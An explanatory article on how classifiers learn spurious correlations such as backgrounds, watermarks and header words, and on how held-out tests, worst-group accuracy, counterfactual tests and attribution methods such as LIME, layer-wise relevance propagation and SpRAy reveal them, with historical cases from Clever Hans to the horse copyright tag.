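# Spurious correlations in classifiers, and why a model's own explanation can miss them

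## How a classifier comes to rely on the wrong feature

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "cow" or "camel" for a photograph, or "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for a chest X-ray. Developers collect examples labelled with the right answer, and a training procedure adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs match the labels. Sometimes the resulting function reaches the right answer by using a feature that merely accompanies what it should recognise, such as the grass under a cow. The statistical link between that feature and the label is a spurious correlation, and a decision rule that relies on it is a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. Several research communities study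 the problem under different names, as Delzer and Bender (2026) complain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. The name "Clever Hans" comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums.

The usual illustration is a classifier for cows and camels, which *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents as a thought experiment. Most pictures of cows show green pasture and most pictures of camels show desert, so a network trained on them would label green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". The idea builds on a real observation in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial image tagger on photographs of cows. The tagger returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for a cow in a pasture, but "cow" was missing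 from its top five labels for two photographs of cows at the seaside. The labels for one included "mammal", while the other got only labels such as "water" and "beach".

### Fitting a function to labelled examples

Suppose the collection holds 1,000 labelled photographs: 475 of cows on grass, 25 of cows on sand, 475 of camels on sand and 25 of camels on grass. Each photograph reaches the classifier as a long list of numbers, the brightness of every pixel. The classifier turns that list into a probability for each label, and how it does so depends on its parameters, which in a neural network often number in the millions. A loss function then scores each output. The loss is small when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability and large when it gives it a low one. Training computes the average loss over the examples, works out which small change to the parameters would lower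 it, makes that change, and repeats the cycle many thousands of times. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write the goal in one line, which for n examples amounts to

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, x for a photograph, y for its label and ℓ for the loss. This method is called empirical risk minimisation, which can be loosely described as "average-error training".

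The formula contains photographs and labels but no term for why a photograph deserves its label. The developer wants the classifier to use the animal's shape, which is the target feature. The background is a cue, meaning that it goes with the label in the training data but does not make the label correct. Both are present in the same pixels, and the loss for a given answer is the same whichever one the classifier used to reach it. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) make this point in their survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, and add that training to minimise average error will favour the cue when it is easier to learn than the target feature. Infinitely many functions also fit any fixed training set perfectly, and developers have limited control over which one training finds, as Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*.

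A simple background rule labels a photograph "cow" if the background is grass and "camel" if it is sand. It is right on 475 + 475 of the 1,000 photographs, or 95%. A simple animal rule uses only the animal. Because some animals are distant or half hidden, it is right 90% of the time in each of the four kinds of photograph. The background rule therefore has a lower average error, 5% against 10%.

In this example, a classifier that uses both the animal and the background can do no better than one that uses the background alone. In a photograph with grass and an animal that looks like a camel, the grass favours "cow" by 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, and the animal's appearance favours "camel" by 9 to 1. Cows and camels are equally common in the collection, so the combined odds are 19 to 9, or about 2.1 to 1, for "cow", a probability of 68%. The best guess is still "cow". The animal's appearance changes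 how confident the classifier should be (over 99% when animal and background agree) but never the label, so the best possible combination also scores 95%.

### Why a held-out test picks the wrong rule

A function can fit its training examples by memorising them. To catch this, developers set some examples aside at random before training and measure accuracy on those. This held-out test detects memorisation, but the examples set aside have the same mix of backgrounds as the rest of the collection. In a held-out test of cows and camels, about 95% of the photographs again show the expected background, so the background rule again scores 95% and the animal rule 90%. A developer who chooses the rule with the higher score will therefore choose the background rule.

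Testing on more held-out photographs from the same source would only measure the 95% more precisely. Arjovsky and colleagues trace the difficulty to researchers' practice of shuffling the data, which doesn't happen in nature. If cows stand on green pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, the difference suggests that the link between cows and pasture is unstable. Pooling and shuffling the pictures removes that evidence. Delzer and Bender note that the examples developers set aside for choosing between models often carry the same spurious correlation as the training data, so the score overstates how well the classifier will do elsewhere.

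In the cow and camel example, using the wrong cue raises the held-out score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) mentions a similar medical case, a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. Each mark reflects a doctor's judgement, which may have drawn on information missing from the photograph, so the most accurate classifier on that collection has to use the ink.

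D'Amour and colleagues are concerned with a different situation, in which several rules score equally well. If the animal rule were also 95% accurate, the held-out test could not distinguish it from the background rule. Training might still return the background rule, because the choice may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers that set the starting parameters. They trained models that differed only in such details, in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health records. The models scored equally well on held-out data but behaved differently on specially designed tests.

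Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features separated the two equally well: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and position. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the experimenters moved the objects, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, which showed that it had learned position.

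### Tests that separate the rules

Moving the stars and moons is an out-of-distribution test, which uses data collected or altered so that the link between cue and label changes. For cows and camels, the simplest version has equal numbers of photographs for each of the four combinations of animal and background. The background then agrees with the animal in only half the photographs, so the background rule's accuracy drops to 50%, while the animal rule's stays at 90%. The background rule's accuracy always equals the share of photographs in which the background agrees with the animal, so it beats the animal rule only when that share is above 90%.

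One can get the same information from the original collection by measuring accuracy separately for each group instead of averaging over all examples. A group is the set of all examples that share one label and one value of the cue, such as cows on sand. Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group.

| | Photographs | Background rule | Animal rule |
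|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Average, same mix as in training | | 95% | 90% |
| Average, backgrounds split evenly | | 50% | 90% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 0% | 90% |

The average hides the failure because the two groups where the background rule is always wrong make up only 5% of the photographs.

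Trained networks rarely follow either rule purely. To measure the effect, Sagawa and colleagues made a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of water or land. Most birds were on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. A standard network trained to minimize average error reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group. With two labels, 60% is not far above guessing, but a network that used only the background would have scored about zero on that group, so this one had evidently learned something about birds too. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), Roder and Schweighofer trained the same type of network in the same way and got 93.6% and 74.9%. The two averages are not strictly comparable because only Sagawa's group weighted the test groups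 by their share of the training data. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy is narrower in the newer results, but it is still almost 19 points.

Both tests have a catch. To sort photographs into groups, or to balance the backgrounds, someone must already suspect the background.

### When a correlation counts as spurious

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when neither variable causes the other and the link comes from chance or from a third factor that affects both. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. The size of the tide and the brightness of the night both depend on the phase of the moon, so one could predict tides from moonlight fairly well, even though the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense.

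Machine-learning researchers rarely define spurious correlations causally. Bell and Wang read 287 papers on the subject and found only 12 that did. In 126 papers, a correlation was spurious because it fails to carry over to new data, in 104 because the feature is irrelevant to the task, in 80 because using it does harm, and in 53 because a person would not use it (some papers gave several of these reasons). The most common reason matches the working definition of Arjovsky and colleagues, who call a correlation spurious if we do not expect it to hold in future as it held in the past. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a correlation that is present in the training data and absent from the test data. In the worked example, 95% of photographs with grass show a cow in training, compared with 50% in the evenly split test.

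This definition leaves open which new data matter. Bell and Wang observe that no function can carry over to every possible collection, because one can always imagine a collection in which a given correlation breaks. Even a classifier that relied on the animal's shape would fail on photographs of people in cow costumes. Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends on the intended use as well as the correlation. If the cow and camel classifier will only ever sort pictures from the same farms and deserts, the background rule is the better of the two by five points. The rule becomes a problem when the classifier has to sort pictures taken elsewhere, such as on a beach.

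Context can also be good evidence. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) argue against calling everything that regularly appears with an object spurious. They tested CLIP, a vision-language model (a model trained on images together with text), on crops and whole scenes. It labelled a tight crop of a car "plug" but labelled the whole scene "car". For another photograph, it correctly labelled the crop "apple" but labelled the whole scene "tennis ball". In their account, a background may be critical, helpful, uninformative or misleading, and the same kind of background can help in one photograph and mislead in another. Snow is reasonable evidence for a snow leopard, but it is misleading when the animal is a cheetah in a South African snowfall. *Presence-Only Geographical Priors for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (2019) describes a method that uses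 context deliberately, by combining an image classifier with an estimate of which species live at the place and time of the photograph. The combination identifies species markedly better than the image classifier alone.

Ordinary image models rely mostly on the object in a picture, but they also use the background. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models on objects cut out of their scenes and placed on plain or noisy backdrops. Accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 percentage points, though some of that may reflect the artificial look of a cut-out. They also erased the object and kept the scene. Six representative models still named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among a thousand categories. A developer who completely removed the background's influence would therefore lose accuracy on ordinary pictures.

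### Three ways to find out which rule a classifier learned

One can test whether a classifier relies on the wrong feature by changing the data and observing the output. The out-of-distribution test and worst-group accuracy do this for whole datasets, while a counterfactual test does it for a single input. For example, one can replace only the grass behind a cow with sand and check whether the label changes.

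One can also apply an attribution method, an external procedure that scores how much each part of the input contributed to the model's output. For images, the result is usually a heatmap laid over the photograph. If the bright areas fall on the grass, the classifier may be relying on the background, even if nobody had considered that before.

Another option is to ask the model why it made its decision. A classifier that can only output "cow" or "camel" can't answer, but a model that produces language can give a self-explanation, an account of its own decision.

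Heatmaps and self-explanations both need checking, and *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) makes a distinction that is essential for doing so. An explanation is faithful if it names what drove the decision, and plausible if it convinces people. Suppose a classifier that follows the background rule correctly labels a camel on sand and explains, "It has a hump and a long neck." This explanation is plausible but unfaithful. "The ground is sand" would be faithful but would sound like a poor reason. A model trained on explanations that people wrote can learn to mention the hump and the neck regardless of what drove its label.

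Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by judging how good it seems. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that readers who already knew how the model decided would not need the explanation, so their ratings measure only plausibility. An explanation can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. People would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, although the highlights have no connection with how the system reached its answers. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn of the same danger in today's language models, whose fluent explanations can persuade people even of wrong answers.

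Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and on which inputs, rather than whether it is always faithful. If a classifier mixes its evidence, as the Waterbirds network seems to, the explanation "the shape of the bird" might be accurate for one photograph and quite wrong for the next.

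## The tank story and the first measured cases, 1960s to 2015

People in the field were telling a story about a classifier that relied on the wrong feature long before anyone published measurements of the problem. In the story, the US Army wanted a neural network that could find camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of each set. It labelled the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then tried it on new photographs, and it did no better than chance. Eventually someone noticed that the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

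Textbooks, lectures and newspapers have repeated this for decades as a warning about held-out tests. It probably never happened.

### Where the tank story came from

In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the writer Gwern compares more than twenty versions of the story and finds that they disagree on almost every detail. In the version Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus published in 1992, the tanks appear in sunshine and the empty woods under cloud. A 1998 version reverses the weather. In a 2012 textbook, the photographer shot the tanks in the morning and the empty woods after lunch, and the network learned the angle of the shadows. In other versions, the network sorts American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood cut-outs. One man recalled hearing a version about pigeons in 1984. The researchers discover their mistake within hours in some versions and during a live demonstration for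 the military in others.

None of the versions can be traced to a report of the experiment. Jeff Kaufman, who also searched for one, points out in *Detecting Tanks* (2015) that the 1992 article calls the story a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus's book from 1992 repeats the article's version almost word for word but drops that label.

The tank story most likely began with a question from the audience at a talk. In a 2013 email to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier, where a speaker described a network that could detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin said that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. He mentioned no test of this idea in the email.

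Gwern thinks the talk was probably about work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who built an early network for finding tanks in aerial photographs in 1962 and 1963. If so, Fredkin's suggestion was probably wrong. A report from the same project describes a step that replaces each point's brightness with, roughly, its difference from the surrounding points. Adding the same amount of light everywhere leaves those differences unchanged. Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, which would explain why nobody published a rebuttal. This reconstruction fits the documents, but the link between Fredkin's talk and Kanal's project is a guess.

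Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, told two such stories in a 2011 interview, Web of Stories' *Embarrassing mistakes in perceptron research*. A friend in Italy had trained a perceptron, an early, simple kind of neural network, to distinguish sheet music of Bach chorales from that of chorales by conservatory students. Minsky noticed that one set had a single whole note in a bottom corner of each page, where the other usually had four quarter notes. The friend checked and agreed that the machine was using this difference. In Minsky's version of the tank story, the cause was that someone had developed two rolls of film differently.

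The chorale story is the better evidence because Minsky was there. But checking the scores could show only that the corner was enough to separate the two sets. To show that the perceptron used the corner, the friend would have had to cover it or swap the notes and run the machine again.

Gwern also argues that the tank story exaggerates the risk. Developers now commonly standardise the brightness of images before training, and randomly brighten, darken, crop and flip them, so overall brightness is of little use to the network. They often start with a network already trained on a large, varied collection. Gwern reasons that if dataset bias often made working systems useless, people would cite those systems instead of a fifty-year-old fiction. Gwern worries more about systems that pursue a badly specified goal, which better data cannot fix.

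This is convincing for brightness, which a developer can vary without changing the correct label. Backgrounds are harder to deal with, because brightening a photograph of a cow doesn't remove the grass.

Gwern's list of real cases also includes one very close to the legend. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich hired students to photograph 54 classes of insects in alcohol, and they worked through one class at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol, in different patterns on different days. The resulting classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a heatmap showed that it was reading the bubbles and ignoring the insects. (The husky and wolf classifier that relied on snow, often retold as a similar accident, was a deliberate construction.)

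### How Pfungst tested Clever Hans

The horse Clever Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher in Berlin, and answered questions by tapping a hoof. He seemed able to add, read, tell the time and name musical notes. In September 1904 a commission of experts concluded that no trickery was involved. *Clever Hans* (1907), by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes the experiments that explained the horse's success.

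Pfungst began by varying whether the questioner knew the answer. He showed Hans numbered cards, sometimes so that nobody present could see the number. Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it and in 8% of 49 trials when the questioner did not. For addition, von Osten whispered one number to the horse and Pfungst another, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, and 29 right when the experimenters repeated each sum with the answer known.

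The horse was therefore picking up something from the people around him. Von Osten believed that Hans could hear questions he only thought, and offered an experiment as proof. When he blocked the supposed sound, for instance with ear-muffs, 95% of the answers were wrong, and when he let it through, all were right. Pfungst repeated the experiment and got correct answers with the horse's ears covered. He also got them when he did not silently think the question. He concluded that von Osten had unwittingly produced the results he expected.

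Pfungst then fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. Pfungst kept 11 more trials separate because he could not tell whether the horse had managed to look. In an earlier attempt with smaller blinders, Hans was right in 24% of the 25 trials in which he certainly saw nobody and in 72% of the 39 uncertain ones. Pooling these two groups, as von Osten did, would give about 53% and suggest that the horse could answer correctly without seeing anyone.

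Pfungst finally found the cue by watching von Osten. Questioners leaned forward a little after asking, and Hans started tapping. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up slightly without knowing it, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. In classifier terms, this was a counterfactual test, and Hans's answer followed the cue.

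Hans's public performances were like a held-out test. He faced new questions every time, but the questioner almost always knew the answer, so the link between the head movement and the correct number held. Pfungst's first experiment broke that link before he had any idea what the cue was. An out-of-distribution test can do the same for a classifier, but only if it changes the condition that matters, which takes some luck.

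### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

A well-documented case comes from a medical project of the mid-1990s. It aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Cooper (1997) compares neural networks, rule learning, logistic regression and several other methods on this problem.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.) The project's researchers nevertheless decided that the networks were too dangerous to use on patients.

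The reason was a rule that another program had learned from the same kind of data. That program was less accurate, but people could read its rules, and one was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

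A held-out test would have confirmed the rule, because the test patients had received the same care. The correlation would have failed once hospitals used the model to decide whom to admit, because they would have sent asthmatics home as low-risk, without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

The researchers inferred that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, though they could not see it by inspecting the networks. Logistic regression had learned it too, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it. The networks could also be fixed, for example by retraining them without the asthma feature, but the researchers worried that the networks might have learned other patterns that nobody had noticed.

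Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to a dataset from the project, with 14,199 patients and 46 features for each. They trained a model that people can read as a set of graphs:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here p is the predicted probability of death and β₀ is a constant. Each f_j is a curve showing how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. The last sum covers ten pairs of features. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843. It had learned the asthma pattern again, but a doctor could remove it by deleting or redrawing a single curve.

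The graphs also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier and more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s team missed such patterns because its rule-learning program produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease. Reading one model was therefore an incomplete check on another trained on the same patients.

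### Telling which collection a picture came from

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, measured the problem in the photograph collections that researchers were using to train and compare classifiers. They took 1,000 pictures from each of twelve collections and trained a classifier to name the collection a picture came from. If all twelve were fair samples of the visible world, the classifier should have done little better than guessing. The best version was right on 39% of new pictures, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training data.

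This was partly to be expected, since some collections favoured city streets and others countryside. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the experiment using only pictures of cars, cropped from five collections. The classifier was right 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The Caltech-101 collection mostly showed cars from the side, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

They then tested whether these differences matter for recognising objects. For each of six collections, they trained a classifier to find pictures containing a car, using 500 pictures with cars and 2,000 without. They tested each classifier on all six collections. The scores below are average precision, which is 100 when a classifier ranks every picture with a car above every picture without one.

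| Training collection | Tested on the same collection | Average on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 |
| PASCAL | 35.2 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 |
| Average | 53.4 | 27.5 |

Single rows can mislead because some collections are easier than others. The bottom row avoids this because each of the six test sets counts equally in both averages. There, the score fell by about half but stayed above the 5 or so that a random ranking would score with 50 car pictures among 1,050. Gwern takes such results as a sign that even these older classifiers had learned something about cars that carried over to other collections.

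The experiment shows a loss but does not identify the cue behind it. A classifier trained on racing cars may fail on family cars because its training data contained none, even if it does not rely on the background. Torralba and Efros raised the question of backgrounds with the example of boats, which nearly always appear on water. They proposed adding many pictures of rivers, lakes and sea without boats, but did not test this.

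More varied data has not eliminated dataset bias. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) repeats the naming game with modern networks on some of the largest and most diverse datasets available. It argues that better models may offset some of the benefit of better data, because they can also exploit the remaining bias more effectively.

### Where researchers placed the fault by 2015

Torralba and Efros chose to "not put all the blame on the algorithms, at least not yet". They argued that no reasonable method will recognise a family car from the side if its training collection contains only race cars seen from behind. Most of their advice was about collecting pictures. They recommended using several search engines in several countries. They also suggested adding mirror images, because an image search for "mug" returned almost only mugs with the handle on the right.

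In *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, Khosla, Zhou and colleagues (2012) called dataset bias "well-known" and doubted that anyone with limited resources could build an unbiased collection. Their method instead changed the training, learning one set of weights common to all collections and a separate correction for each. They still treated the bias as a property of the collections, and the method needed to know which collection each picture came from.

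Finding a particular cue still took someone who knew the subject and looked closely, as Minsky had with the chorales and doctors could with the asthma graph. This was feasible for a pneumonia model with 56 graphs. But when Caruana and colleagues trained the same kind of model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, it had more than 4,000 terms. In the paper, they examined only the six most important terms for each of three patients.

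## Explanation methods that exposed snow and watermark cues, 2016 to 2019

A model with thousands of terms is too large for a person to read through, and a neural network can have millions of parameters. Attribution methods instead explain one prediction at a time. LIME showed that a wolf classifier responded to snow, and layer-wise relevance propagation showed that a horse classifier responded to a copyright tag. These are the best-known examples of classifiers that relied on a spurious cue, and Delzer and Bender still cited both as popular examples in 2026.

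### How LIME explains a single prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs no access to the inside of the classifier, only the ability to feed it inputs and read its outputs. For a photograph, LIME works as follows:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar, neighbouring pixels.
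2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives to the label in question, such as "wolf".
4. Weight each copy by how closely it resembles the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from which patches were visible, using only a small number of patches, and highlight those that count in favour of the label.

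In symbols, the fifth step looks for the linear model g that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here x is the original photograph, z is an altered copy, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which patches of the copy are visible. The classifier's output is f(z), D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how fast the weight π falls as that distance grows.

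Suppose a photograph has only two patches, an animal and the snow behind it. The classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.90 for the whole picture, 0.85 with the animal greyed out, 0.20 with the snow greyed out, and 0.15 with both greyed out. A linear model fits these four numbers exactly. It starts at 0.15 and adds 0.70 if the snow is visible and 0.05 if the animal is. LIME would therefore highlight the snow.

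Greying out random combinations of patches can reveal cues that hiding one patch at a time would miss. If there is snow on both sides of the animal and either side is enough for "wolf", hiding one side changes nothing, so the snow could wrongly appear irrelevant. Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar effect in classifiers of book and DVD reviews. These classifiers relied on at most ten words per review and were simple enough to read, so the researchers knew which words they used. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. A procedure that removed one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, where a single change often has no effect.

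The linear model only approximates the classifier, and only for inputs close to the one photograph. Because the copies are random, a second run can give somewhat different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook several sources of uncertainty in LIME explanations.

### Message headers, and snow behind wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It classified 94% of held-out messages correctly, but for one message LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are header words unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those came from the atheism group.

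To measure how much this mattered, they collected 819 web pages on each subject. The classifier was 57.3% accurate on these pages, not far above guessing. They also trained a second version after removing many of the words that would not carry over. It scored lower on held-out messages (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). As with the cows and camels, a developer who trusted the held-out test would have chosen the worse classifier. People recruited online who were not machine-learning experts could usually pick the better one after reading explanations of a few messages. Other recruits marked irrelevant words for deletion, and the classifiers retrained without those words did much better on the web pages. Three rounds took the recruits less than 11 minutes.

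The wolf experiment was smaller and more artificial. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately made a bad classifier to test whether people would notice that it was bad. They chose 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and then trained a logistic regression on features from an early layer of Inception, Google's pretrained image network. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

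The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's labels but no explanations. Two labels were wrong: a wolf without snow was labelled "husky", and a husky on snow was labelled "wolf". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions.

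Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and afterwards 3 did. The number who named snow or the background as a feature the classifier might be using rose from 12 to 25. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each one named such a feature.

The explanations probably helped, since a rise from 12 to 25 is large even for such a small group. But no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the gain could have come from a second look. Nearly half the students had already named snow, along with other patterns, after seeing only the ten labels, two of which were mistakes that pointed directly to it. The experiment shows that people can recognise a conspicuous cue once LIME highlights it. It is weaker evidence about cues that nobody has planted, because Ribeiro and colleagues chose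 the cue, the training photographs and the ten test cases.

### How layer-wise relevance propagation works

Unlike LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation uses the internals of the classifier. The method, described in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), starts from the score the network outputs for a label, such as "horse". It divides this score among the neurons in the last layer before the output, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, and so on back to the pixels. Each pixel's final share is its relevance, and a heatmap shows the relevance of all the pixels.

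Each neuron passes its relevance back in proportion to what it received on the way forward:

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Here R_k is the relevance of neuron k, a_i is the output of a neuron i that feeds it, and w_ik is the weight of the connection between them. The sum runs over all the neurons that feed k. The relevance of neuron i is the sum of the shares it gets from each neuron it feeds.

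For example, suppose the score for "horse" is 10 and is divided between neurons A and B in proportion to their contributions, giving A a relevance of 8 and B a relevance of 2. If three quarters of A's input came from a tag in the corner and one quarter from the animal, A passes 6 to the tag and 2 to the animal. If B's input came equally from both, B passes 1 to each. The tag ends up with 7 and the animal with 3, which again add up to 10.

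The method's central requirement is that the total be conserved, but this does not determine how to divide the score. Bach and colleagues give an example of a rule that conserves the total but makes no sense, because it gives every pixel the same sign as the final score. No pixel could then count as evidence against a horse in a picture that the classifier labels "horse". They therefore describe relevance propagation as a set of constraints that several formulas can satisfy. The formula above produces enormous shares when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because the sum in the denominator is then close to zero. One remedy adds a small number to the denominator, and another handles positive and negative contributions separately.

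Different formulas give different heatmaps, so researchers need a way to compare them. One test scrambles the regions of a picture in order of relevance, starting with the highest. If the heatmap is faithful, the classifier's score should fall faster than it does when regions are scrambled in random order. A follow-up paper, *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015), applied this test to an older type of classifier, and the heatmaps passed. The best-performing formula does not strictly conserve total relevance.

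### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

That older type was a Fisher vector classifier, which summarises the statistics of many small image regions and applies a linear classifier to the summary. The follow-up compared it with a neural network on PASCAL VOC 2007, a long-standing benchmark of 9,963 photographs. On horses the two were almost equal, with average precisions of 80.45 for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60 for the network.

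For a photograph of a horse and rider, the network's heatmap highlighted the animal and the person, while the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap almost entirely highlighted a copyright tag in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and the tagged photographs came from the same horse-themed website. The tags also appeared in the test photographs, so using them improved the classifier's score on the held-out test.

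Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, made the case widely known. (Lapuschkin published the two earlier papers as Sebastian Bach.) They used counterfactual tests to confirm what the heatmap suggested. When they edited the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. They also placed a sports car on a green meadow, and the classifier labelled the image "horse" only after they added the tag. Across the test photographs, the classifier recognised a considerably larger share of horses with a tag than without one.

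The heatmaps also gave some support to a suspicion Torralba and Efros had raised in 2011, that boat classifiers rely on water. The Fisher vector classifier's evidence for "boat" came mainly from the water at the bottom of the picture, and boats that hid part of the water counted against the label. The classifier labelled a photograph of a shipwreck on land "aeroplane", whereas the outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for the network's "boat" label.

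Lapuschkin and colleagues offer several reasons why the network did not rely on these cues. It had learned from ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection, before training on the PASCAL photographs. The Fisher vector classifier was trained only on the PASCAL photographs, and its design splits each picture into fixed areas, which makes it easy to learn that a certain corner matters. These explanations are plausible, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of the design from the effect of the extra training data.

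### Grouping the heatmaps of a whole dataset

Someone had found the tag by looking at heatmaps one by one, which takes too long for a large collection. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the heatmaps into groups so that a person has to check only a few examples from each.

SpRAy first computes a heatmap for every photograph with a given label and shrinks it to a coarse grid, here 20 by 20 cells. It then links each heatmap to the few others most similar to it. If the classifier uses the same strategy for every photograph, the links should join all the heatmaps into a single cluster. If it uses a very different strategy for some photographs, their heatmaps should form a separate cluster with few links to the rest.

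To count the clouds, SpRAy uses a matrix called the graph Laplacian:

$$L = D - W$$

The matrix W records which pairs of heatmaps are linked, and the diagonal matrix D records how many links each heatmap has. The number of zero eigenvalues of L equals the number of clusters with no links between them. Real clusters usually have a few links between them, so in practice one looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a sudden jump.

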